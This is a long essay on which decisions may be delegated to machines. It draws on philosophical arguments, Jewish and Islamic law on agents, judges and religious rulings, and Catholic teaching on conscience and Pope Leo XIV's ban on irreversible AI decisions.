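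Consistency can also spread a mistake. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, which wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms. A skewed score can affect every court that uses it, while a prejudiced judge affects only one courtroom. Sunstein's point that an algorithm gives identical results in identical cases is true of a fixed formula, but language models can change their answers when someone rewords the question.

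These replies all limit the cases in which the second premise is true, but they don't help when the machine is better at the whole task. Anyone who still wants a human to decide in those cases has to argue that recognition, right reasons or personal judgment is worth the additional mistakes, and has to be willing to say so to the people who suffer from them.

Even when a system is more accurate than an expert, the expert does not always have to hand over the whole decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, in which the expert gives a superior system's output special weight but considers it together with other evidence. A hospital or court could measure whether the expert's additions make the result better or worse.

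### Which arguments depend on competence

| Argument | What it mainly rests on | Effect of a more accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | The act itself | None on what is lost, but the price of refusing rises |
| Practical wisdom | Competence | Weakens, apart from the claim about character |
| Right reasons | The act itself | Still applies, but fewer errors may outweigh it |
| Recognition respect | The act itself, with some standing | Still applies, but fewer errors may outweigh it |
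| Robbins | Partly competence | Weakens if people can check the machine's reasons; the worry about values remains |
| Constitutively personal judgment | The act itself | None, if one accepts the axioms |
| Hard choices | The act itself | None, since there is no best answer to find |
| Moral understanding | The act itself | None on understanding, but refusing to defer costs more |

In these arguments, philosophers have spent surprisingly little time on standing, or who gave the machine the authority to judge, and more on the inner capacities machines lack. A parliament or a religious court might object that nobody appointed the machine, and that objection doesn't depend on whether the concept of recognition respect is coherent.

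### What argument can tell us about communities

Most of this literature is Western and secular. Torrecilla Pinero says his axioms come from the Western tradition, and the others draw on Aristotle, Kant and twentieth-century English-speaking philosophers. McGrath calls the oddness of moral deference a "datum", but it may mainly reflect the intuitions of people trained in academic philosophy. Someone raised to believe they have a duty to follow a qualified religious scholar might find Eleanor's behaviour ordinary, and question only whether her friend was qualified to guide her.

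Philosophers can use argument to show a community what its objections imply. If villagers oppose an automated land court only because it makes mistakes, they lose their reason to object once it makes fewer than the elders do. A better error rate wouldn't answer their objection if they say the elders must decide because the land is theirs to look after. But philosophers cannot establish by argument which of these the villagers believe, how many mistakes they would tolerate, or whether they would use the machine anyway when the elders were slow. Tasioulas declines to list the decisions that a right to a human decision should cover because he thinks philosophers have no special authority on the matter, and Susienka leaves where to draw the line to public deliberation.

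## Jewish and Islamic law on agents, judges and religious rulings

Rabbis and Muslim jurists were working out what one person may do for another more than a thousand years before computers existed. Their texts are good evidence of what religious authorities teach, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary believers think or do. For example, in 2019, 18 rabbis of Judaism's Conservative movement voted on whether a Jew may ask a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath. The vote doesn't show how many members of their synagogues ask a smart speaker to turn on the lights on the Sabbath.

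### Acting through an agent in Jewish law

The Jewish law of agency, shlichut, determines when one person's act counts as another's. Its main source is Kiddushin, the part of the Talmud that deals with betrothal. The Talmud records several centuries of rabbinic debate, and halakhah, or Jewish law, is still based on it. A man may betroth a woman in person or through an agent, and she may accept in either way. From such cases the rabbis drew the general principle that a person's agent is like the person. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha found it in Exodus, where God commands the whole assembly of Israel to slaughter the Passover lamb, although only one member of each group does the slaughtering.

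Agents could make decisions as well as carry them out. The Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics' *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the case of a farmer who appoints someone to set aside the priests' share of a crop, normally about a fiftieth. If the agent sets aside a fortieth or a sixtieth, the gift is still valid. But agents had less room for error when they could harm the person who sent them. Brothers who divided an inheritance usually had to accept a mistake of less than a sixth. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, an online edition of the Talmud page, the fourth-century rabbi Rava makes an exception for a brother whose agent made the mistake. That brother can cancel the division by saying that he sent the agent to help him, not to harm him.

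The rabbis also asked whether an agent could appoint another agent. A husband who wanted a divorce had to give his wife a written bill, which an agent could deliver. According to one early teaching, if he said "deliver this bill", the agent could send somebody else, but if he said "you, deliver this bill", the agent could not. Rava added that an agent can pass on a document but not a spoken instruction, so if a husband told three men to write a bill and give it to his wife, they had to write it themselves. This rule resembles the Latin maxim against passing on delegated power, although Rava's reason was that the men had received only words.

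In Jewish law, whether someone could be an agent depended mainly on legal standing rather than skill. The *Shulchan Arukh*, a sixteenth-century law code (available on Sefaria), allows men and women to serve, but not children, people without legal competence or non-Jews. The Talmud bases the exclusion of non-Jews on a verse about tithes, from which Rabbi Yannai inferred that agents must belong to the covenant, as the people who appoint them do. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, points out that non-Jews can act as agents for one another, and that the nineteenth-century authority Moses Sofer accepted a non-Jewish agent where non-Jewish law had a similar institution. A slave could not receive a woman's bill of divorce on her behalf, because the laws of marriage and divorce did not apply to him.

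Jews may walk only a limited distance on the Sabbath, but they can extend the limit by placing food at a chosen spot beforehand. Under the Talmud, the arrangement is invalid if an elephant or a monkey carries the food, unless the sender watches the animal deliver it and has asked a competent person to receive it. Later jurists called the animal's role the "act of a monkey" and relied on the idea to let husbands send bills of divorce by courier, provided that a qualified agent received the bill. By the same reasoning, a machine can make the delivery without being anyone's agent.

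### No agent for a transgression

The rabbis ruled that there is no agency for a transgression, meaning that the wrong did not count as the sender's act, so a thief could not blame whoever sent him. They reasoned that an agent should obey the master (God) over the student (the sender) when their words conflict. If someone sends a competent adult with a flame and it burns a neighbour's property, only the adult who carried it is liable. There were a few exceptions, such as the misuse of property consecrated to the Temple, for which the sender was liable if the agent had followed instructions.

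The rule assumes that the agent could have refused. The rabbis tested this assumption on a courtyard, which in their law could acquire ownerless objects for its owner. They considered a case in which it "acquires" somebody else's goat. Ravina said that a sender escapes liability only if the agent is personally bound by the commandment. Rav Sama said that the agent must have been able to choose. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. Nevins reasons that autonomous machines also meet neither condition, so whoever put the machine to work remains liable.

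Later jurists disagreed about the purpose of the rule. A lecture summary on the website of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham gives two explanations. The first, attributed to Rabbi Akiva Eiger, is that the agent is responsible because he chooses freely. The second, from a commentator known as the Sma, is that the sender can plead that he never imagined the agent would listen to him. Neither explanation helps someone who gives a machine an unlawful order, since people generally expect machines to obey. The comparison with a courtyard is less exact for language models, because they refuse some requests. They come a little closer to meeting Rav Sama's condition, but not Ravina's, since no commandment binds them.

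In another, less reassuring Talmudic case, the person carrying the flame is a child or lacks legal competence. The sender is then exempt in a human court and liable only under "the laws of Heaven". The child doesn't pay either, so the neighbour gets no compensation. Anyone who applies the old rules to machines has to explain why the courtyard case is a better precedent than this one.

### Commandments tied to one's own body

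Isaiah di Trani, a medieval Italian commentator known as Tosafot Rid, asked why, if an agent is like the sender, a man cannot have a friend wear tefillin or sit in a sukkah for him. Tefillin are small leather boxes containing verses of scripture, strapped to the arm and head, and a sukkah is the temporary hut of the autumn festival. According to Dafyomi.co.il's summary, he answered that God gave these commandments to the person's own body. A husband who sends a bill of divorce through an agent is still the one divorcing, because the bill is written in his name. A friend can also build a man's sukkah, but the man does not fulfil the commandment if the friend sits in it in his place.

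Aryeh Leib Heller's eighteenth-century commentary *Ketzot HaHoshen* objects that doing nothing oneself can't be what makes agency fail. Without the special rule about transgressions, a person who sent an agent to commit a crime would count as having committed it, despite having done nothing physically. Heller proposed that agency transfers actions but not bodies. If Reuben puts on tefillin for Simeon, the act of putting them on may count as Simeon's, but the boxes are still on Reuben's head.

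Divrei Chaim (2008), a blog on Talmudic subjects, explains one of Heller's proofs. Under biblical law, a husband could annul some of his wife's vows, but only after hearing of them. The medieval authority known as the Rosh ruled that an agent's hearing did not count as the husband's. Only actions can be delegated to an agent, and hearing is something that happens to a person, not something he does.

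Both explanations are based on the act itself. The Talmud also teaches that even when an agent may fulfil a commandment, it is better to do so oneself, a teaching Taragin discusses in *Mitzva Bo*.

### Judges, witnesses and the golem

Judging was a separate office with its own qualifications. Three judges heard an ordinary dispute over money, and 23 heard a capital case, including the trial of an ox that had killed someone. Tractate Sanhedrin barred very old men and men without children from judging capital cases, even if they were skilled jurists. Commentators explained that such men might lack the tenderness that comes from raising children.

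Courts normally required two witnesses to testify in person. Classical law excluded relatives of the parties, habitual gamblers, people who lent at interest, children and, in most matters, women. Under Deuteronomy, witnesses who conspired to convict an innocent person received the punishment they had planned for their victim. In capital cases the rabbis rejected testimony from anyone who could not face that penalty. A camera cannot be punished, so it cannot serve as one of the two witnesses, even though it may record a killing more accurately than a bystander.

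The closest thing to an artificial person in the Talmud is a man whom Rava created by mystical means and sent to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to him, received no answer and told him to return to his dust. Later Jews called such a being a golem. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (died 1718), whose family believed an ancestor had made one, asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten needed for certain prayers.

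In favour of counting it, Ashkenazi cited a Talmudic teaching that whoever raises an orphan is like a parent to the child. A being created by a righteous Jew might similarly count as his offspring. But Zeira had destroyed the man Rava had made, and Ashkenazi thought he would not have done so if the man could have completed a minyan. He also thought that Zeira's act was not murder, because he read a verse in Genesis as protecting only those formed inside a human being.

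Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, was surprised that his father had found the question difficult. Emden reasoned that children did not count towards a minyan even though they were certainly Jews, so a being with no intelligence could hardly count. He thought Rava's man had followed gestures, as a trained dog does, and was an animal in human form.

Other rabbis set different limits on what a person could create. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, contrasts the sixteenth-century mystic Moshe Cordovero, who thought it preposterous that a person could give a creation a human soul, with Gershon Leiner, a Hasidic rabbi who thought a perfectly righteous person could make a complete human being. Leiner believed Rava had failed to do so only because he was not quite righteous enough.

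Emden's objection was largely about competence, and a language model could easily have answered Zeira. Ashkenazi's point about birth would still apply however capable a machine became. Neither was asking whether a golem could decide a lawsuit, but it would be odd to refuse to count one as the tenth person at prayers and then accept it as one of three judges.

### The Conservative ruling of 2019

Daniel Nevins wrote his responsum, a formal answer to questions of Jewish law, for the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards. The committee approved it on 19 June 2019 by 18 votes to none, with no abstentions. Its rulings guide the movement, though individual rabbis still decide for their own congregations. Nevins addressed three questions:

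1. Are Jews liable under halakhah for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath?
2. Should designers build Jewish ethical principles into systems for transport, medicine and war, and let those systems make life-or-death decisions?
3. Could a robot perform a commandment, or count as a person, or even as a Jew?

He started from the law of agency, under which a machine cannot take liability away from people because it is neither bound by commandments nor free to refuse. But the law of damages led him toward a different view. A man who ploughs with an ox on the Sabbath is fully liable because the yoked animal is like a tool in his hand, while a man who drives a loaded donkey is less liable because the donkey walks of its own accord. This distinction goes back to the medieval scholar Nahmanides. In a 2018 article, the Orthodox rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka applied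 it to driverless cars, where the passenger chooses the destination but the car controls when it brakes and turns. They also compared a crash to a collision between two people who are both entitled to run in a park. They concluded that users should not be liable for freak accidents they could not have anticipated.

Nevins praised their analysis but thought it too narrow, because if each layer of automation reduces liability, people can arrange their affairs so that nobody is liable for anything. He quoted Aharon Lichtenstein, a prominent Orthodox scholar, who had warned near the end of his life that a brilliant thief could commit the perfect crime by using methods that were indirect enough, and had called on leading rabbis to close this loophole. Nevins argued that there must be some way to divide liability among the people who design, make, sell and use a machine, but he did not work out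 the shares.

He ruled that asking a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath violates only the least severe kind of rabbinic prohibition, which can give way to illness, human dignity or the needs of a commandment. For example, he would permit a driverless car to take a frail person a short distance. A robot may bring tefillin or a prayer book to someone who cannot move, but the person must perform the commandment. A machine may also assist in visiting the sick and comforting mourners, but a human must begin and complete the act.

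He was strictest about decisions on life and death. In his view, only humans have "the right and the responsibility" to make them, and humans must supervise AI systems and authorise any lethal action, "whether in transportation, medicine or in warfare". He was still willing to write rules for a car that might have to kill someone. He began with a Talmudic story about two travellers in a desert, one of whom has only enough water for one person to survive. Ben Petora says that they should share it and die together. Rabbi Akiva says that the one holding the water should drink, because "your life comes first". In another passage, a man asks Rava whether he may obey an order to murder someone to save his own life. Rava says no, and asks him why he thinks his own blood is redder.

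From these sources Nevins derived an order of priorities:

1. The car should try to avoid endangering anyone.
2. If it cannot avoid a collision, it should damage property rather than people.
3. If somebody is likely to die, it should protect its own occupants, while doing whatever else it can for the pedestrian.

He added that the system should consult humans in any life-or-death situation unless the delay would itself endanger life. That exception covers nearly every car crash, because a car half a second from hitting a pedestrian has no time to consult anybody. Humans still decide in a sense, but they are the designers, who decide years in advance about a type of accident rather than a particular pedestrian. The ruling matters much more in a hospital, where a family and its doctors usually have hours or days to discuss whether to turn off a ventilator.

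Some of Nevins's reasons are now dated. In 2019 he doubted that an armed robot could reliably tell a child holding an ice cream from a soldier pointing a pistol. In *Thinking about AI*, a 2023 newspaper article, he admitted that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. His main reason doesn't depend on accuracy. He argued that a moral agent must be able to feel guilt, know that it will die and answer for what it does. His later summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, states only that a human must remain responsible, which leaves open who decides. The responsum itself requires people to authorise lethal acts as well as answer for them.

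### The Orthodox dispute over expertise and authority

Orthodox rabbis have argued more directly about whether a computer could rule on halakhah. The Israeli rabbi Yaakov Ariel says it cannot, because only human thought can decide the law. He cites Rabbi Menashe Klein on checking Torah scrolls, which even a small copying error can make unfit for use. Klein thought it was better for a person to check a scroll and make a mistake than for a computer to check it and make none. This is an unusually clear example of a non-delegable decision, because Klein accepted a worse result to have a person do the checking.

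Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, calls Klein's view absurd. If Ariel is worried about mistakes, Abraham says, he should test the machine. Rabbis could give it the ordination exams and evaluate its rulings, as they do with human candidates. To the worry about authority, Abraham replies that today's rabbis have no formal authority either. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient times, could issue binding rulings, but people rely on modern rabbis because they are experts. Abraham argues that a machine with enough expertise would deserve the same reliance. He thought that machines were not yet capable of the most creative legal reasoning, but expected that they would be in time.

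The argument works if a rabbi's authority consists of expertise, but other Jewish writers describe that authority differently. Scribe Quarterly (2025) explains that in the Talmud, a person's authority came partly from skill and partly from lineage, meaning the teachers they had learned from. A speaker on 18Forty said that a rabbi's authority comes from the community, not from a diploma. On either account, a machine could pass every exam without becoming a rabbi. On the second, though, a program could presumably become one if a community accepted it. Abraham similarly argues that a local rabbi's position depends on communal acceptance, not on any special human essence.

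Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, another Israeli, objected that a good rabbi fits a ruling to the person who asks for it. Abraham replied that this isn't necessarily the rabbi's job, and that a rabbi should set out the permissible options and their drawbacks and let the questioner choose. So although Abraham would let a machine replace the rabbi, he would leave more of the decision to the person asking than many human rabbis do. Cherlow's position has another weakness. Grossman quotes him as saying that, on the accepted religious view, AI indistinguishable from human intelligence "will never be created". A prohibition that depended on this prediction would lose its basis if the prediction proved wrong.

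Publishers of Jewish texts have been more cautious than Abraham. Sefaria labels its AI-generated material and describes it as an aid to learning, not a replacement for a reader's rabbi or teachers.

### Acting through an agent in Islamic law

Wakala, the Islamic law of agency, has much in common with shlichut. In a well-known report, the Prophet Muhammad gave Urwa al-Bariqi one dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and returned with the other sheep and the dinar. The Prophet blessed his trading, and jurists have discussed ever since how far an agent may depart from instructions.

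Classical jurists generally let people appoint agents for anything that they could lawfully do themselves and that did not require them in person. That includes buying, selling, collecting debts, pursuing a lawsuit, contracting a marriage and pronouncing a divorce. The agent must be of sound mind, usually needs permission to appoint another agent, and loses the power to act when the principal dies. Nobody, however, can say the daily prayers for someone else or swear an oath in their place. A witness cannot send an agent to testify either, because testimony depends on what that witness saw and on whether the court trusts that witness. (In some cases jurists did allow one witness to report another's testimony.)

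The pilgrimage to Mecca is an exception, although it is at least as physical as wearing tefillin. A woman told the Prophet that her father was too old to stay upright on a mount, and asked whether she could make the pilgrimage for him. He said yes. Most schools of law therefore allow a proxy for someone who has died or is permanently unable to travel, but not for a healthy person who would rather stay at home. The obligation belongs to the individual, but the law allows a substitute when the obligation would otherwise go unfulfilled.

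### Judges, muftis and ijtihad

An Islamic judge, or qadi, is appointed and gives judgments that bind the parties. A mufti gives fatwas, which are legal opinions that no court enforces. The qualifications differ accordingly. Most classical jurists restricted judgeships to free men, although the Hanafi school allowed women to judge some kinds of case. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian authority, accepted women, slaves and blind people as muftis. He also accepted a mute person who could write or make signs that others understood, so the silence that counted against Rava's man would not have disqualified a mufti. A mufti still had to be a Muslim of sound mind who was both learned and upright.

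The highest level of learning qualifies a jurist for ijtihad, or independent reasoning from the sources of the law to a ruling. Al-Ghazali, writing around 1100, said such a jurist must know, among other things, about 500 legal verses of the Quran, the relevant reports about the Prophet, the points on which scholars had already agreed, and enough Arabic to interpret the texts. He did not require jurists to memorise all this, as long as they could find it when they needed it. Software can meet many of these requirements, but deciding which text should prevail when two seem to conflict is harder.

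Islamic tradition also treats mistakes by qualified and unqualified judges differently. According to a famous saying of the Prophet, a judge who reasons carefully and reaches the right answer earns two rewards, and one who reasons carefully but gets it wrong still earns one. Al-Nawawi commented that this applies only to qualified judges, and that an unqualified person who gives judgment sins even if the answer is correct.

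This resembles Klein's preference for the human who made a mistake, but al-Nawawi's reason was that an unqualified judge who gets the right answer does so by chance. That isn't true of a system that gets 990 out of 1,000 cases right. Applying his rule to such a system requires another reason, such as that a judge must be a morally responsible Muslim.

### Taqlid and the duty to follow a scholar

Taqlid means following a jurist's ruling without knowing the evidence for it. Most Sunni jurists consider it a duty for laypeople, who cannot perform ijtihad, and often cite the Quran's instruction to ask those who know. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century scholar from Cordoba, rejected taqlid for everyone and told laypeople to ask for the evidence. Most classical theorists held that someone who can perform ijtihad, unlike a layperson, may not simply adopt a colleague's ruling.

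Muslim jurists worried more about the person giving moral guidance, while philosophers who are suspicious of moral deference usually worry about the person deferring. A layperson has to ask someone whom others know to be qualified, and must therefore judge whom to trust. When muftis disagree, some jurists let the questioner choose between them, while others say to follow the more learned one. A fatwa does not excuse people who know that it rests on false information. The Prophet reportedly told one man to consult his own heart, whatever opinions others gave him.

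Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, makes the duty unusually specific. A layperson follows a marja, a senior jurist whose rulings guide their religious practice. Standard manuals require the marja to be a sane adult man, a Twelver Shi'i, of legitimate birth, just, and alive. If the leading jurists disagree, the layperson should follow the most learned. People whose marja dies may often keep following him if a living marja approves, but a beginner may not start with a dead jurist. Sunnis have no such rule, and the founders of their four main schools died more than 1,100 years ago. On the fundamentals of the faith, such as the existence of God, the Twelver manuals do not permit taqlid (deferring to a jurist), so believers must be convinced for themselves.

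Even if a chatbot trained on everything a deceased marja had written gave exactly the answers he would have given, a beginner could not follow it, just as a beginner may not follow his printed rulings. The rule bars beginners from following a deceased marja, however accurately his answers are reproduced.

### Muslim bodies on artificial intelligence

In May 2025 a council of jurists meeting in Doha adopted the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Academy belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states. The resolution makes developing and using AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

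1. Its purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

None of the conditions concerns fatwas or reserves a decision for a human. The first would rule out a machine mufti if it were unlawful for a machine to issue fatwas, but the resolution does not settle whether it is. The council had also reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which ICESCO, an educational and cultural organisation of Muslim countries, issued in 2025. The council recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality. The answer could affect wakala, since an agent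 needs legal capacity and a program without it can only be a tool that someone else uses.

The following month, the Academy's Secretary General, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, spoke about fatwas at a workshop organised by Singapore's Mufti Office. According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* (2025), he welcomed AI for speeding up research, compiling texts and connecting legal maxims to new situations. But he said that it lacks the qualifications for ijtihad and cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence. In his view, only scholars who know the Quran, the Prophet's example, the purposes of the law and the disagreements among jurists should issue fatwas, and they could use AI to communicate with the people who ask. This was a senior official's view, not a council resolution. Some organisations already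 let chatbots answer questions about Islamic law.

Sano compared issuing fatwas without qualifications to practising medicine without a licence. The comparison combines two objections, lack of competence and lack of standing. Jurists could test how well AI weighs evidence by giving it disputed cases, as Abraham wanted rabbis to do, but someone would still have to decide whether a machine can hold a licence.

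He also advised even qualified scholars against issuing fatwas individually on complex public questions, such as those in economics, medicine or the environment. He wanted specialised councils to decide these questions because the consequences are so far-reaching. On this view, a mufti may tell a neighbour how to make up a missed fast but should leave a ruling on a national banking system to a council.

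In August 2025, fatwa authorities from many countries met in Cairo for a conference on forming a sound mufti in the age of AI. Its theme, like Sano's speech, emphasized the human scholar's training. Better training for a model might answer Sano's complaint about conflicting evidence, but it would not make the model upright in the sense classical jurists required of muftis and witnesses. Those jurists assessed uprightness by how someone lived, including whether they kept up their prayers and avoided serious sins.

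## Christian teaching on conscience and irreversible decisions

A Sunni layperson who follows a qualified mufti in good faith has generally done what Islamic law requires. Catholics also have official teachers, the pope and the bishops, but Catholic theology says that believers must make the final judgment of conscience, which no teacher can make for them. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, relies on this judgment in his teaching on AI and has added a rule against giving machines irreversible decisions.

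### Conscience as a person's own judgment

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose work still shapes Catholic moral theology, used "conscience" to mean the act of applying what one knows to a particular case, rather than the guilty feeling people often mean by the word. The Church's *Catechism* likewise defines it as a judgment of reason about a concrete act that someone is about to do, is doing or has done. A bookkeeper who knows that fraud is wrong exercises her conscience only when she applies that knowledge to a particular act, such as by recognizing that signing the invoice on her desk would be fraud.

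An employee who is unsure whether to sign an invoice can ask a priest or a lawyer, but she still has to judge whether the advice is sound and whether to act on it. Even handing over that judgment would require her to judge whether to do so. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can delegate their conscience, so a rule against delegating it would forbid nothing. But she can stop using her conscience by signing whatever her manager or the software puts in front of her.

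Aquinas held that people who act against their conscience do wrong even when it is mistaken, because they are choosing what they believe to be evil. But he didn't think every mistake was an excuse. A man who sleeps with a woman he sincerely mistakes for his wife is excused, but a man who thinks adultery is permitted is not, because he ought to have known better. Catholics therefore have a duty to form their consciences with the help of scripture, other people's advice and the Church's teaching. John Henry Newman, the English convert and later cardinal, wrote in 1875 that if he had to propose a religious toast after dinner, he would drink to conscience first and to the Pope afterwards. He was also scornful of people who used the word "conscience" to mean doing as they liked.

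This doctrine comes close to defining a non-delegable decision, since it treats doing the right thing against one's conscience as worse than following an honest mistake. But it concerns a person's own acts. Under it, a parole board member should not cast a vote she believes is unjust. Like Raz's independence condition, however, it does not explain why a prisoner's release should depend on her vote at all.

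### Why confession needs a priest

In confession, Catholics tell their sins to a priest, who absolves them by granting God's forgiveness. Under canon law, the Church's legal code, only a priest can do this, and he normally needs official permission, though any priest may absolve someone who is dying. The Church teaches that Christ gave the apostles authority to forgive sins and that ordination passes it on. Since Augustine's dispute with the Donatists, a strict North African movement, around 400, Catholic theologians have also held that a sacrament is valid even if the minister is a bad man. A corrupt priest can therefore absolve a patient when a saintly nurse cannot. The restriction rests almost entirely on the priest's standing, so better advice from a chatbot would not affect it.

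In confession, penitents must do their part themselves, because nobody else can be sorry on their behalf. They may use an interpreter, but in 1602 the Vatican condemned the view that someone could confess by letter or messenger to an absent priest and receive absolution from him.

Other sacraments have looser rules. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even someone who is not a Christian, provided they intend what the Church intends. A bride or groom who cannot attend the wedding can marry through a proxy, who must have a written mandate to marry one named person. The proxy only conveys the absent person's consent, so if that person revokes the mandate before the ceremony, there is no marriage, even if nobody at the church has heard.

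### From *Antiqua et nova* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Shortly before his death, Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments. Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to the subject. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers, and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

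In §99 of the encyclical, Leo denies that AI has a moral conscience or bears responsibility for what it does. The 2025 note had already said that, between humans and machines, only humans are moral agents, who act freely and accept the consequences. It also warned that complex systems make it hard to find out who is responsible for a bad result, and called for accountability at every stage. The note did not forbid all delegation, but it said that people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible "for the power they have delegated". This responsibility resembles the common law's non-delegable duty.

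Leo goes further than the note on everyday administration. The note quoted Francis's advice to be "cautious" about letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour. In §§102–103, Leo warns against fully delegating decisions about employment, credit and public services. Because he says "fully", an employer could presumably let software sort 1,000 applications, but not let it reject 950 of them without anyone looking.

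Francis said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". In §198 Leo extends the ban beyond killing and forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He also sees value in building sound judgment into such systems. This is compatible with the ban because a system that only advises can still mislead people, and one that wrongly recommends a target does harm even if an officer makes the final decision. A weapon might also be allowed to withhold fire without human approval, but not to open fire.

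In §§199–200, Leo requires that people be responsible for the use of force, that they have time to judge, and that civilians be protected. Diplomats are still arguing over similar conditions. The requirement of time has the most practical effect. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, and even a conscientious officer could do little more than check that the form was complete.

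The encyclical is stricter on some points, but not on medicine. The Vatican had already said in its note that decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI", whether or not anyone could reverse them. Read literally, this would rule out the insulin pumps that adjust a diabetic's dose every few minutes. The Vatican's reason was that doctors must use all their skill and judgment for the people in their care and respect informed consent. A doctor who prescribes the pump to a willing patient has arguably met both requirements.

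### How much depends on what AI lacks

Leo's case against machines making lethal decisions can be set out in four steps:

1. A decision to end a life requires a moral judgment, and someone who can answer for it.
2. Only a being with a conscience can make such a judgment or answer for it.
3. AI has no conscience.
4. Therefore people must not entrust the decision to AI.

The third step is a claim about what AI is, so better performance would not refute it. *Antiqua et nova* says in a footnote that a future system might appear truly intelligent but would still be merely "functional". Catholics who believe that conscience belongs to beings with a spiritual soul have a reason to accept this. Other people may agree that today's systems have no conscience, but they have less reason to be sure that no machine could ever have one.

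Some of the Vatican's supporting reasons concern competence. The note objects that personal data can reflect society's prejudices and that people often cannot follow how a system reached its answer. Engineers might at least partly fix both problems.

One argument for keeping a human in charge is that someone must answer for a death and courts cannot punish software. This argument seems at first to need no theory of the machine's inner life, but it does not ensure that a human makes the decision. A general could accept the blame for everything an autonomous weapon did without choosing a single target, just as a minister answers for officials' decisions under the Carltona principle. Requiring time to judge addresses this gap because the responsible person must consider the decision before it takes effect.

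Armies also let junior soldiers decide whether to shoot, sometimes in less than a second. Leo can answer that the soldier has a conscience and can refuse. That is a good answer, but it returns to the claim about what machines lack.

Another argument concerns mercy. In a passage that the note quotes, Francis said that algorithms must not exclude forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change". Calvin Alexander's case in Louisiana shows why, since his risk score took no account of what he had done in prison to reform. A better tool could count his courses and his clean record, and some prisoners would go home earlier. But if mercy means a person choosing to treat someone less harshly than they deserve, a more generous formula still wouldn't provide it. Legislators can also be merciless, as they were when they took away Alexander's hearing.

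Mercy is a strong reason for human judgment in sentencing and parole, where someone has done wrong and another person can forgive it. It is less relevant to credit, because a bank that turns down a loan isn't punishing the applicant, who probably wants a fair assessment more than forgiveness. The argument in §198 therefore depends mostly on the claims that AI has no conscience and cannot bear responsibility.

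### Whether "irreversible" can mark the boundary

The obvious reason for singling out irreversible decisions is that people can correct a machine's other mistakes. A bank can unblock a card that its software wrongly blocked, but nobody can bring back a man whom a drone has killed.

Most decisions are neither fully reversible nor fully irreversible. A surgeon cannot put back a healthy kidney, but a patient can usually stop taking a tablet. An official can restore a housing benefit after eight months, with arrears, but by then the family may have lost the flat. A rejected job applicant can appeal, although someone else will have the job. Whether a decision is reversible often depends on how long an appeal takes and who can afford one, so a government could move decisions out of the forbidden category by hiring more appeal officers. That might be good, but it suggests that irreversibility depends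 partly on institutions.

Doing nothing can be irreversible as well. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, with no human involved. Because the decision to shock may be irreversible, a strict ban on machines making irreversible decisions would require the device to wait for a cardiologist while the patient died.

Consent distinguishes the defibrillator from an autonomous weapon better than the existence of an earlier human decision does. The cardiologist and the patient agreed on the device and its settings months earlier, but a commander could also say that the real decision was made in advance, when he chose which kinds of target the weapon may attack. The patient agreed to a device that acts for the patient's benefit, while the people in the weapon's path agreed to nothing. A failing heart also leaves no time to consult anyone. When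 an army has no time to consult anyone, it is often because it chose to fight at that speed.

Irreversibility works better as a warning than as a complete test. A workable rule would forbid machines from making decisions that gravely harm someone who has not agreed to the risk, when no appeal could repair the harm and a person could judge the case in time. This would cover lethal targeting, deportation to a dangerous country and the withdrawal of a ventilator against a family's wishes, but not automated defibrillators or most loan refusals.

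Since 2018 the Catholic *Catechism* has called the death penalty inadmissible, partly because execution permanently takes away a guilty person's chance of redemption. Here irreversibility is a reason for nobody, human or machine, to order an execution. Irreversibility therefore supports keeping a decision with humans only if humans may sometimes rightly make that decision.

Leo has described the boundary in other ways since the encyclical. On 28 August, he told a group of public administration specialists it was a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI, warns against entrusting decisions about life*. In an address in St Peter's Square on 16 September, he warned against getting used to delegating to algorithms "decisions that are the sole preserve of the human conscience"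 (Leo XIV, 2026, *Full text*).

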